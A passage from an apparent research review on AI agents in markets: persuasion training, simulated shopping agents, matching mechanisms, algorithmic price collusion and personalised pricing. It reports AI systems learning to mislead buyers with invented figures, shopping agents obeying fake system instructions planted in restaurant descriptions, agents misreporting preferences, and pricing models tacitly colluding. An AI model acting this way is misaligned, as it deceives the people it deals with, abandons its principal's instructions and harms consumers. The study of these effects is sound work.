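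The abstract also gives gains in percentage points but harms as relative increases, which explains some of the contrast between small gains and large harms. A 5.9% gain means that the model won 5.9 more contests per hundred, while a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation means about 0.3 more misleading pitches per hundred. The harm is clearer in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with invented figures almost tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

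The measures are fairly narrow. El and Zou count a message as disinformation if it contains a number or quantitative claim that is missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This measure would miss a false claim without numbers, and it would flag a true figure that was missing from the source. The populism measure looks for phrases such as "take back", which many honest politicians use. The researchers also labelled 100 messages by hand, 20 for each measure. Their labels matched GPT-4o's for 18 of 20 messages on each of four measures and for 16 of 20 on unsafe encouragement.

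Llama's social media posts are an exception to the general rise, because they won more contests while invented figures became less common. With text feedback, Qwen and Llama started far apart but ended up with fairly similar rates of invented figures, 4.79% and 5.53%. Perhaps this audience liked a certain style of post, and training moved both models towards it. An accurate post can be as catchy as an inaccurate one, so accuracy and attention may not compete here in the way the omitted-attribute theorem assumes.

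Qwen's sales pitches show the opposite pattern. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15, but the model won almost no extra sales. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones and report no model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from competition. Their error bars come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

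Results were more mixed with a second simulated audience, for which GPT-4o mini received only each person's age, sex, education level, income level and urban or rural home. Training again increased wins in all three tasks, and misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. Invented figures in campaign statements stayed about the same on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, invented figures fell in three of the four runs and rose by 77% in the other. Whether training increases or reduces a harm depends quite a lot on what the audience rewards.

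El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on 38 people, who compared 49 pairs written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person judged many pairs, so the evidence is a little weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

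This check shows that persuasion learned from a simulated audience can work on people, but not that people rewarded deception. In that run, training added only about 3 flagged pitches per thousand, far too few to explain a 6-point gain unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading claims. Most of the improvement probably came from changes that the harm measure doesn't cover, such as livelier writing.

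The simulated customers also had no way to look up a claim, return a disappointing product or stop trusting a seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication, which would reduce the harm. The models tested were also small. A larger model might find persuasive facts that these overlooked, or it might deceive more skilfully, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

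A training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so even a small seller could afford to optimise its advertising this way. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected a job with election content, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### When AI agents do the shopping

A simulated audience becomes more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Customers' agents look for Mexican restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. Every customer, business and price is invented.

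The agents try to maximise what their customers gain from a purchase:

gain = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items, so a meal that costs $10 on average has a value of $20. If an agent finds the right dishes and the requested free parking for $9, its customer gains $11. If it pays $7 at a restaurant without parking, the customer loses $7 because the fit is 0.

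With ordinary keyword search, leading models did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Market designers hope for this kind of benefit from AI agents, which can ask about parking with hardly any effort, while a person would have to phone each restaurant.

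Longer lists of search results reduced total consumer gains. In a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, going from 3 results to 100 cut these gains by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not lead to better choices.

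One likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, took the first offer from contractors 60% of the time and the third 13%.

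Through this habit, the customer's agent sets incentives for businesses. The agent is told to look for low prices and a good fit, but if it buys from whoever answers first, businesses earn more by answering quickly than by improving their food. Nobody chose that incentive, but a restaurant owner would discover it from the sales figures, much as creators find out what a recommender promotes.

How much customers would lose by accepting the first offer depends on how much the offers differ. In a related test of position in the search results, Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses. If the offers in the first-offer test were also identical, accepting the first one did no harm, and an agent would have had little reason to wait. The businesses also never learned or adapted during the experiments, so the simulation did not test the plausible prediction that they would race to respond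 faster.

Some restaurants had deceptive descriptions, with fake Michelin recognition, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants or fake system instructions to choose one restaurant. The deceptions hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although strong fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to the restaurant with the fake instructions.

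The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves, so the test shows when deception increases sales, not whether an AI seller would think of it. El and Zou provide some evidence that one would, since their sellers sometimes misled buyers without being told to. Training can produce deception that nobody intended if it reinforces whatever sells and some buyers can't tell honest descriptions from deceptive ones. Sellers would gain much less from deception if most buyers used an agent as resistant to it as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

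Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost gains to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives, because each agent had instructions to pursue exactly what its customer wanted. Better models may therefore fix many of these problems. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact error rates are probably a poor guide to current systems. The preference for early offers appeared in every model and was more widespread than the vulnerability to manipulation.

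### Real belongings and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real goods. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they would like their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the workplace messaging system without consulting the employees again.

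Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know which run would count. It was one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

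In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four runs, the same item sold for $2.68 more with Opus as the seller's agent and for $2.45 less with Opus as the buyer's. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. Someone who sold one item and bought another would end up about $5 worse off with Haiku as their agent in both deals. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

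Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, so part of the estimated price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities. An item was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The people with weaker agents mostly did not notice. Participants rated each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily happen by chance.

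That is weaker evidence than it might seem. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions and cancelled out, and with only 28 people, a real but moderate preference for Opus might not show up clearly. The basic point is still plausible, because a seller who gets $38 for a bike normally never learns that a better agent would have sold it for $65. Consumers who don't know what they missed have little reason to switch agents or complain.

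The Haiku agents were trying to serve their owners, so this isn't a case of incentive misspecification. The price effects moved money from one colleague to another. If everyone switched to Opus, the bargaining advantage would largely cancel out, and the group would gain only from the extra deals. But markets already give more weight to people with more money, and unequal agents could add to this if richer people can buy better ones.

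Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price buyers paid. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, mainly because those sellers had asked for higher prices in their interviews. The choice of model mattered more than the negotiating style. Users may therefore gain very little by telling a weak agent to be tough, although a sample of this size could miss small effects.

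The agents made mistakes even in this friendly market. One bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Another, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human on the internet and had lost track of its role as an agent. Inventing the move gave the agent no obvious advantage, so some falsehoods in AI-mediated markets may not be caused by the reward.

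### Rules that make honesty the best policy

The agents in these markets choose what to say in open-ended conversation. A market designer can instead ask each participant to rank the options and use a mechanism to decide who gets what. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara apply to three schools, X, Y and Z, each of which has one place. Ann and Ben prefer X, then Y, then Z. Cara prefers Y, then X, then Z. School X gives priority to Ann, then Ben, then Cara, while school Y gives priority to Ben, then Cara, then Ann. School Z takes anyone.

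Boston used to assign school places with a rule now known as the *Boston mechanism*. Each school first considers the pupils who ranked it first, and its acceptances are final. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each. Ann and Ben prefer X, and Cara prefers Y. If all three are honest, Ann gets X and Cara gets Y. Ben loses to Ann at X, finds Y full and ends up at Z. If he had falsely ranked Y first, he would have beaten Cara and got his second choice, and Cara would have gone to Z despite telling the truth. The rule therefore rewards applicants who know when to misstate their preferences.

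Under *deferred acceptance*, schools accept applicants only provisionally. When X turns Ben down, he applies to Y, which drops Cara because Ben has priority there. Cara applies to X, which keeps Ann, and then gets a place at Z. Ben gets Y without lying, and no lie could get him X, because Ann wants it and has priority there. In general, deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants but not for schools.

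But people often misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy, because they misunderstand or distrust the matching rule. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether AI agents do better. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash played five agents applying for five places. The researchers used five sets of preferences, described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everyone else's preferences, which made any profitable lie easier to find.

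The study covered five mechanisms. Besides the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance, these were:

- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, which runs deferred acceptance again after removing applications that displaced someone else without helping the applicant. It is not strategy-proof.
- *Random serial dictatorship*, in which applicants choose in a random order. It is strategy-proof.
- *Top trading cycles*, in which applicants can trade their priorities with each other. It is also strategy-proof.

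For comparison, the agents also negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. Hoshino and colleagues checked whether the results were *stable*, meaning that no applicant and school would both rather have each other than what they got. The honest Boston example is unstable because Ben and school Y would both rather have each other. Deferred acceptance gave stable results in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the researchers paired the negotiating agents at random, the figure never exceeded 60%. Agents who could choose their negotiating partners did better and reached 99% or 100% in a few settings, but in most they remained well below deferred acceptance.

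A result is *efficient* if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Random serial dictatorship produced efficient results in at least 99% of trials in every setting, compared with at most 46% for randomly paired negotiators. At least in these small markets, a good rule was much more reliably efficient than letting capable agents negotiate.

The agents were also more honest than people when honesty was in their interest. Given two sets of preferences from an earlier laboratory experiment, they reported them truthfully 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for the human participants. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, the figures were 87% and about 70%. Hoshino and colleagues had expected AI agents to be less honest than people under this rule because it can reward lying, but the agents that did lie often made themselves worse off.

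The same models lied far more often under the Boston mechanism than under the other rule, and many of the liars got better places at the expense of others. A designer who counts on an AI agent's training to keep it truthful could be badly disappointed if the rule rewards lying.

This is some evidence that AI makes badly specified incentives worse, but the experiment had no matching human group for the Boston mechanism. Hoshino and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people also avoided honest reports under this rule, but often failed to find the lie that would help them most. If AI agents find it more reliably, they would do more harm to honest applicants, and a city that still used such a rule would have a stronger reason to replace it. But agents in a real admissions system would know much less about the other applicants, so lying would be riskier.

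Strategy-proof rules did not guarantee honesty. Under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, Gemini's rate of truthful reporting was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not. The agents may have misunderstood top trading cycles, the more complicated procedure, or overthought it. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the researchers described the market as one for jobs, although the underlying problem was identical. Standard theory does not account for this effect.

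Some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompts mentioned neither. They presumably knew these from published research. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that designers should publish clear explanations of their rules for AI models to learn from. That seems sensible, but the high rates of honesty may not carry over to a mechanism that published research doesn't cover. If agents rely on what they read about a rule, someone could also mislead them with false claims about it, much as fake instructions misled some of the shopping agents.

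The researchers also gave each agent its applicant's true ranking. A real agent would have to find out the ranking first and could get it wrong, as the case of the man with two identical snowboards shows. A strategy-proof mechanism gives an agent no reason to misreport the ranking it holds, but the mechanism will still use that ranking if it is wrong.

### How real the stakes were

The matching experiment had the lowest stakes, since nobody would attend the schools or take the jobs. The restaurants and payments in Magentic Marketplace were also fictional. El and Zou added human judges, who earned $12 an hour whichever pitch they chose and never bought the product. Only Anthropic had people hand over their own belongings. They did so after one of its four runs, but the buyers started with money from their employer.

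Higher stakes could push the results either way. A company with millions of dollars at risk would train its sales agent for much longer than an hour or two, and its customers would lose real money if the agent misled them. But the company would also face refunds, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, none of which the simulated sellers faced. The Project Deal participants were colleagues who would see each other again, and at least one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted people to think he was nice.

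The experiments with the clearest evidence of deception or manipulation are among the least realistic. The market with real goods was deliberately not very competitive, so it didn't test whether agents would stay honest under commercial pressure. The simulated markets were short, so their agents had little chance to learn from repeated encounters, unlike the sellers in price-collusion experiments, who meet many times.

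## Competing pricing and trading algorithms: simulations, market data and court cases

Sellers who repeatedly face the same rivals can end up charging high prices without agreeing to. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. It is usually legal, and sellers did it long before they had software, mostly in small markets where they could see each other's prices. Pricing algorithms might make it easier or more common.

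A shop owner wants profit and tells the software to maximise it. If prices rise, the software has done what its owner wanted. Any failure is one of social alignment, because the reward leaves out what customers lose.

### Why a seller might leave its price alone

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make. For a market of 100 potential buyers, their demand formula gives these profits per period:

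| Situation | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The competitive price is the equilibrium for sellers who meet only once. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Suppose both sellers start at the monopoly price:

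1. A cuts its price to 1.66 and earns about 7.5 more in that period.
2. B sees the cut and lowers its own price. Both end up at 1.47, where A earns 11.4 less per period than it did at the start.
3. After a while both raise their prices again, because both earn more that way.

In this example, A loses more in one period of punishment than it gained by cutting its price. If A expects the punishment, it has no reason to cut its price, and an outside observer may see only steady high prices.

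A price cut is more profitable when the rival responds slowly. If B took seven periods to notice, A would gain about 52, and the punishment would have to last about five periods to cancel that. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that software can detect and answer a price cut so fast that the cut is hardly profitable. This speed is probably the main reason to expect amplification, since a human manager who checks rivals' prices once a week cannot punish a cut within minutes.

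Calvano and colleagues measure the result with an index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. If each seller earns 32, the index is (32 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or 0.85.

The index covers only the sellers' side. When prices in this market rise from competitive to monopoly levels, the two sellers together gain about 23, while buyers lose about 39 by the standard measure of consumer surplus. Buyers lose more than sellers gain because sales fall from 94 units to 73, and nobody benefits from the lost sales.

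### Learning to collude by trial and error

The sellers in this simulation used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations with 15 prices to choose from in each, so the program kept 3,375 scores. After each period it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

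new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on the future, set at 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose those with the highest scores. They had no information about demand, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

Across a wide range of learning settings, the index ended up between 0.70 and 0.90. The programs punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. With three or four sellers, the index was lower but still substantial.

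High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that learns badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed conditions that collusion depends on. When they reduced the weight on future profits to 0.35, so that later punishment hardly mattered, the index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. Most of the remaining 0.16 could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs without memory, which cannot punish rivals, also earned only modest extra profits. In the setting they studied most closely, about half of the sessions ended in an equilibrium, and in the others the programs were usually close to their best response.

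The programs were very slow, however, taking 850,000 periods on average to settle at the midpoint of the settings. That is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, or about 20 months for one that changes them every minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that prices start to rise much earlier. Still, few companies would let a program experiment with random prices for long, so for several years the slowness was a good reason not to treat the result as a practical concern.

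### Language models that worry about price wars

Language models need no such training period, because they already have general knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in nearly the same market. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, the main experiment still uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Two copies set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each was given all past prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and could write notes for its next decision. Neither was told that its competitor was a computer program.

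Fish and colleagues instructed both models to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. They tested two wordings of the prompt. One repeated the instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. They ran each wording 21 times and looked at the last 50 periods.

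Prices and profits were above the competitive level with both wordings. The first wording led to clearly higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The second wording added no new information, because models given the first also had the information that a lower price sells more. But the two texts differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the effect to one phrase.

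This is hard for regulators to police, because neither prompt mentions collusion and a lawyer could easily approve both. A company that tested several prompts and kept the most profitable one might choose the first wording without knowing why it worked. Both sellers used the same wording in the main experiment, so we can't tell from the result whether one seller would gain by switching alone.

Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause of the high prices. They split the models' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. About 60% of those came from models with the first wording. The researchers then reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and resumed the run. The model set higher prices than it had without that sentence.

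The replacement test shows that a model sets higher prices when it has such a plan. It is weaker evidence about how much of the overall effect comes from fear of price wars, because fewer than 3 in 1,000 sentences mention them. We would also expect a model to follow most plans put in its notes. But the models' pricing also suggests that fear of price wars plays a part. When a rival cut or raised its price, the models tended to do the same, and the response faded over several periods. It was stronger with the first wording.

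The experiment largely answers the objection about slow learning, since 300 daily price changes take less than a year. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with random noise in the market, unequal sellers, different algorithms on each side and GPT-5.2, a much newer model. So better reasoning doesn't seem to remove the effect, and it could even make it worse, because sellers who compete repeatedly can earn more by keeping prices high.

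Firms can also avoid competition by means other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which language-model firms selling several goods divided the market by each specialising in some of them, again without direct communication. It also cites work in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. The habit of accepting the first offer, seen in Microsoft's simulated market, is the kind of bias they could exploit.

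### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where prices are public, so both researchers and pricing software can follow them closely. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins, the difference between price and cost, changed after AI pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, explain that the team inferred adoption from four measures of a station's behaviour: how often it changed its prices in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. For each measure, they found the week of the sharpest change. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station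 as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, as the researchers expected from the software makers' promotional material, but the method must have misclassified some stations.

Stations that choose to buy pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. Headquarters have helped stations pay for new technology before, so a station may adopt the software because of its brand, regardless of local conditions. This method would give misleading results if the brands that adopted the software had also done something else at the same time to raise margins.

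Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted. In Assad's 2020 draft, the pattern was similar but the estimates were lower, at 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted.

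A 40% higher margin raises the price by much less than 40%. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre, the increase would be about 3 cents. That is a small amount for one driver, but it adds up over a whole country.

This study comes fairly close to the comparison we need to test for amplification, because the stations presumably wanted profit before 2017 too, and it was their pricing tool that changed. Monopoly stations saw no increase, which suggests that reduced competition was responsible for the increase elsewhere. If the software earned more by predicting demand better or by charging different customers different prices, monopoly stations should have benefited too, though they may have had less to gain.

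The stations' later behaviour is consistent with punishment. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, while its response to price rises did not change. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that simple price matching would look similar.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* by Brown and MacKay shows how fast software could raise prices even without any punishment. Suppose one shop changes its prices weekly, while its competitor's software checks them every hour and always goes slightly lower. The slower shop gains few customers from a price cut, because the competitor undercuts it within the hour. The slower shop may as well keep its price high, and the faster shop can then charge more too. This version needs only one fast seller, so it doesn't fit the German data very well, where margins rose only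 if every station had adopted the software. But Brown and MacKay also find that prices can reach collusive levels when all sellers use fast algorithms, without the usual strategies of collusion. The German results can't easily rule that out. Drivers would suffer the same harm, but a ban on punishment strategies would not remove it.

Results from Sweden are less worrying. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found that stations with AI pricing had somewhat lower margins on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Only a handful of stations used AI, so they would rarely have competed with each other, and the German pattern would not predict higher margins in that case. The Swedish study is therefore consistent with the German one, but it shows that AI pricing need not raise margins by itself. Simpler rule-based software was common in Sweden, and in markets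 with two stations, algorithms reacted faster to price cuts than people did.

### Shared software and the RealPage cases

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021) points out that it is also unclear whether the German stations used the same software. The answer affects both how their pricing is explained and how the law applies. Competitors who use the same provider may not need to learn each other's behaviour, because a provider that collects data from all of them and recommends prices to each can coordinate them even if they never speak to each other. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, with the provider as the hub.

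The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about rents and leases, which the software then used in its recommendations.

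In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement for a court to approve. RealPage agreed to the following terms, among others:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use competitors' confidential data.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
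- RealPage has to remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions or aligned the prices of competing users.
- A monitor appointed by the court checks compliance, and RealPage helps the government in its case against landlords.

The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing by RealPage. It shows what the government considered dangerous, but it is not a court finding that the software raised rents.

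*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites some evidence from Calder-Wang and Kim that a common pricing algorithm in rental housing takes competitors' profits into account when it sets rents. A landlord acting alone would ignore the profit a neighbouring building makes when a rent increase sends tenants there. Software that counts that profit will recommend a higher rent. An earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study also found some benefits to competition, so the efficiency argument has more support for rents than for German petrol.

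*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* studies a similar arrangement in electricity markets, where owners of large batteries have outside companies bid for them. The paper argues that a shared provider leads all its clients to respond similarly to the same information, and that this can happen wherever competitors delegate frequent decisions to the same provider. When a reform gave bidders better information about the state of the market, they bid higher when power was scarce and lower when it was plentiful. Some of this is useful, because batteries should save their power for when it is most needed, but it is hard for a regulator to distinguish from market power, which also raises prices when supplies are short.

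States have gone further than the settlement. In October 2025, New York passed a law that prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from several owners and recommends prices or lease terms. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits pressuring anyone to adopt the prices that such an algorithm recommends.

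These rules address shared software. Two companies with separate language models that learn to avoid price wars would probably not violate the Californian law, because they share no algorithm and have no agreement. The settlement wouldn't prevent this either, as the models in Fish and colleagues' experiment received no confidential data about the competitor, only its prices. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries the law allows a company to adopt pricing software independently, because competition authorities look for communication between companies.

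Officials may be losing patience with this defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But Glad was warning about companies' internal controls, and his remark does not change the legal definition of collusion.

### AI traders

The same problem takes a different form in financial markets, because a trader with private information profits by hiding it. Suppose several speculators know that a share is worth more than its price. If they all buy a lot, the price rises quickly and most of the profit disappears. If they all buy a little, each earns more, but the price stays wrong for longer.

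In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in simulations that AI speculators can learn to trade less aggressively without any agreement or communication. One of the two ways they do this closely resembles the price war between shops. The speculators trade cautiously until a suspicious price movement triggers a period of aggressive trading, which lowers everyone's profit.

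The other way, which Goldstein (2026) calls "artificial stupidity" in a presentation for a European Central Bank forum, requires no strategy. When prices are very noisy, an algorithm may try aggressive trading, lose money through bad luck and give up on aggressive trading too early. Cautious trading leads to fewer unlucky losses, so the algorithm keeps using it. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they all earn more than they would in a competitive market.

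Calvano and colleagues thought that programs that fail badly at optimising would soon disappear and would not concern the authorities. That seems less certain here, because a shared mistake can be profitable, which leaves the programs' users no reason to look for it. It would also be hard to prosecute, because the programs do not punish one another. Goldstein reports that both kinds of collusion make markets less liquid, so it is harder to trade without moving the price, and make prices less informative. Other investors and companies rely on the information in prices, so the collusion also harms people outside the trade.

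A second paper from the same group, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, models algorithms that consider how their trades will affect later prices, alongside investors who buy because a price has been rising. The AI speculators can buy together, wait for these investors to push the price up further and then sell together. For example, if the speculators buy at 100 and the followers push the price to 110, the speculators take most of the gain and the followers lose money when the price falls. Knowledge at Wharton's account of the research, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026), describes this trading as coordination to manipulate such investors.

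This plan is harder to sustain than a high petrol price, because each speculator would like to sell just before the others. The algorithms now trade too much, rather than too little as in the earlier result, so an authority that looked only for unusually quiet trading would miss it. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows that real trading firms have done this. An actual market would have many more traders, some of whom could profit by betting against the bubble. The model allows for such traders but assumes that their resources are limited.

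### How closely the simulations match real markets

Nearly all of the simulated markets have a few fixed sellers who see each other's prices perfectly and face no new competitors. Collusion is harder in most real markets. Petrol stations come unusually close to the simulated conditions, which may be why the effect appeared there, and it would be unwise to apply the German figures to clothing or restaurants. But many online markets also have public prices, which software makes easy to monitor.

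Pricing algorithms can only collude if people let them set prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that many people distrust algorithms, and that studies which ignore this may overestimate the risk of collusion. This objection has some force for small businesses but less for chains, where headquarters can decide for hundreds of shops. Three of the four major petrol chains in Sweden already use rule-based algorithms from outside providers.

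In both the simulations and the German data, pricing software raises profits when it can respond to a rival's price cuts, and does little when there is no rival or when it cannot punish those cuts. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than another simulation with high prices would be. The rent cases support a related claim, that competitors can coordinate through a shared provider, and would be just as serious if no algorithm had ever learned to collude by itself.

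Clark and Ershov suggest that, before companies use pricing software, authorities test it by simulating price cuts and watching how it responds. For language models, Fish and colleagues' results imply that the test would have to cover the prompt as well as the model, and companies can change prompts quickly. Even so, an authority can repeat the same test on a program many times, which it can't do with a sales manager.

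## Prices and pay adjusted to each person

An online seller can quote each customer a different price, and a platform that hires drivers or couriers can offer each of them different pay. In these cases AI sets the incentive itself, one offer at a time. Economists call charging customers different prices for the same thing *price discrimination*, a neutral term that also covers student discounts.

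### One price or three

Suppose a company sells a subscription that costs nothing to supply to one more customer. Three people would pay at most $100, $60 and $30 a month for it. *Consumer surplus* is what the subscription is worth to each buyer minus the price they pay, added up over all buyers.

| Prices | Profit | Buyers served | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 for everyone | $120 | 2 | $40 |
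| $100, $60 and $30 | $190 | 3 | $0 |
| $80, $50 and $25 | $155 | 3 | $35 |

The seller's best single price is $60, because a price of $100 would earn only $100 and a price of $30 only $90. A seller who knew exactly what each buyer would pay could charge that amount and sell to all three, but none of the buyers would gain anything. A seller who is less sure would charge a bit less to avoid losing the sale, as in the last row. Two of the three buyers are then better off than at $60, but total consumer surplus falls because the first buyer pays $20 more.

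If the third buyer would pay $50 instead of $30, the seller's best single price is $50, and everyone buys at that price. Separate prices can't bring in anyone new, so the seller's entire gain comes from the buyers. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) argues more generally that price discrimination raises overall welfare only if it serves a significant number of new customers, and that even then the less price-sensitive customers often lose.

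### Estimating what someone will accept

A seller can't observe the most a person would pay. But it can show random prices to many people, record who buys, and fit a model that predicts purchases from the price and each person's characteristics. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used a model of this form:

probability of buying = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × price))

Here a is how attractive the service is to a particular customer, and b is how strongly a higher price puts that customer off. The system estimates both from the customer's characteristics, then picks the price that maximises price times probability of buying. If a is 0 and b is 0.01, that price is about $128, with a 22% chance of a sale. For a customer whose b is half as large, the price is about $256, with the same chance of a sale.

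The two economists tested this with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service, in 2015. The customers were small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees, so the "consumers" in the results are businesses. In the first experiment, 7,867 firms that reached the payment page each saw one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399 a month, compared with the normal price of $99. The firms' answers to registration questions, such as where the job was and what benefits it offered, gave the model 133 variables.

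ZipRecruiter was charging far less than the most profitable single price, which Dubé and Misra estimated at $327. Charging that price would raise expected profit by 55%, even though the share of firms buying would fall from 25% to 12%. Personalised prices, ranging from $126 to $6,292, would raise expected profit by a further 19%. Total consumer surplus would be 25% lower than at the single price, although 63% of firms would be quoted less than $327.

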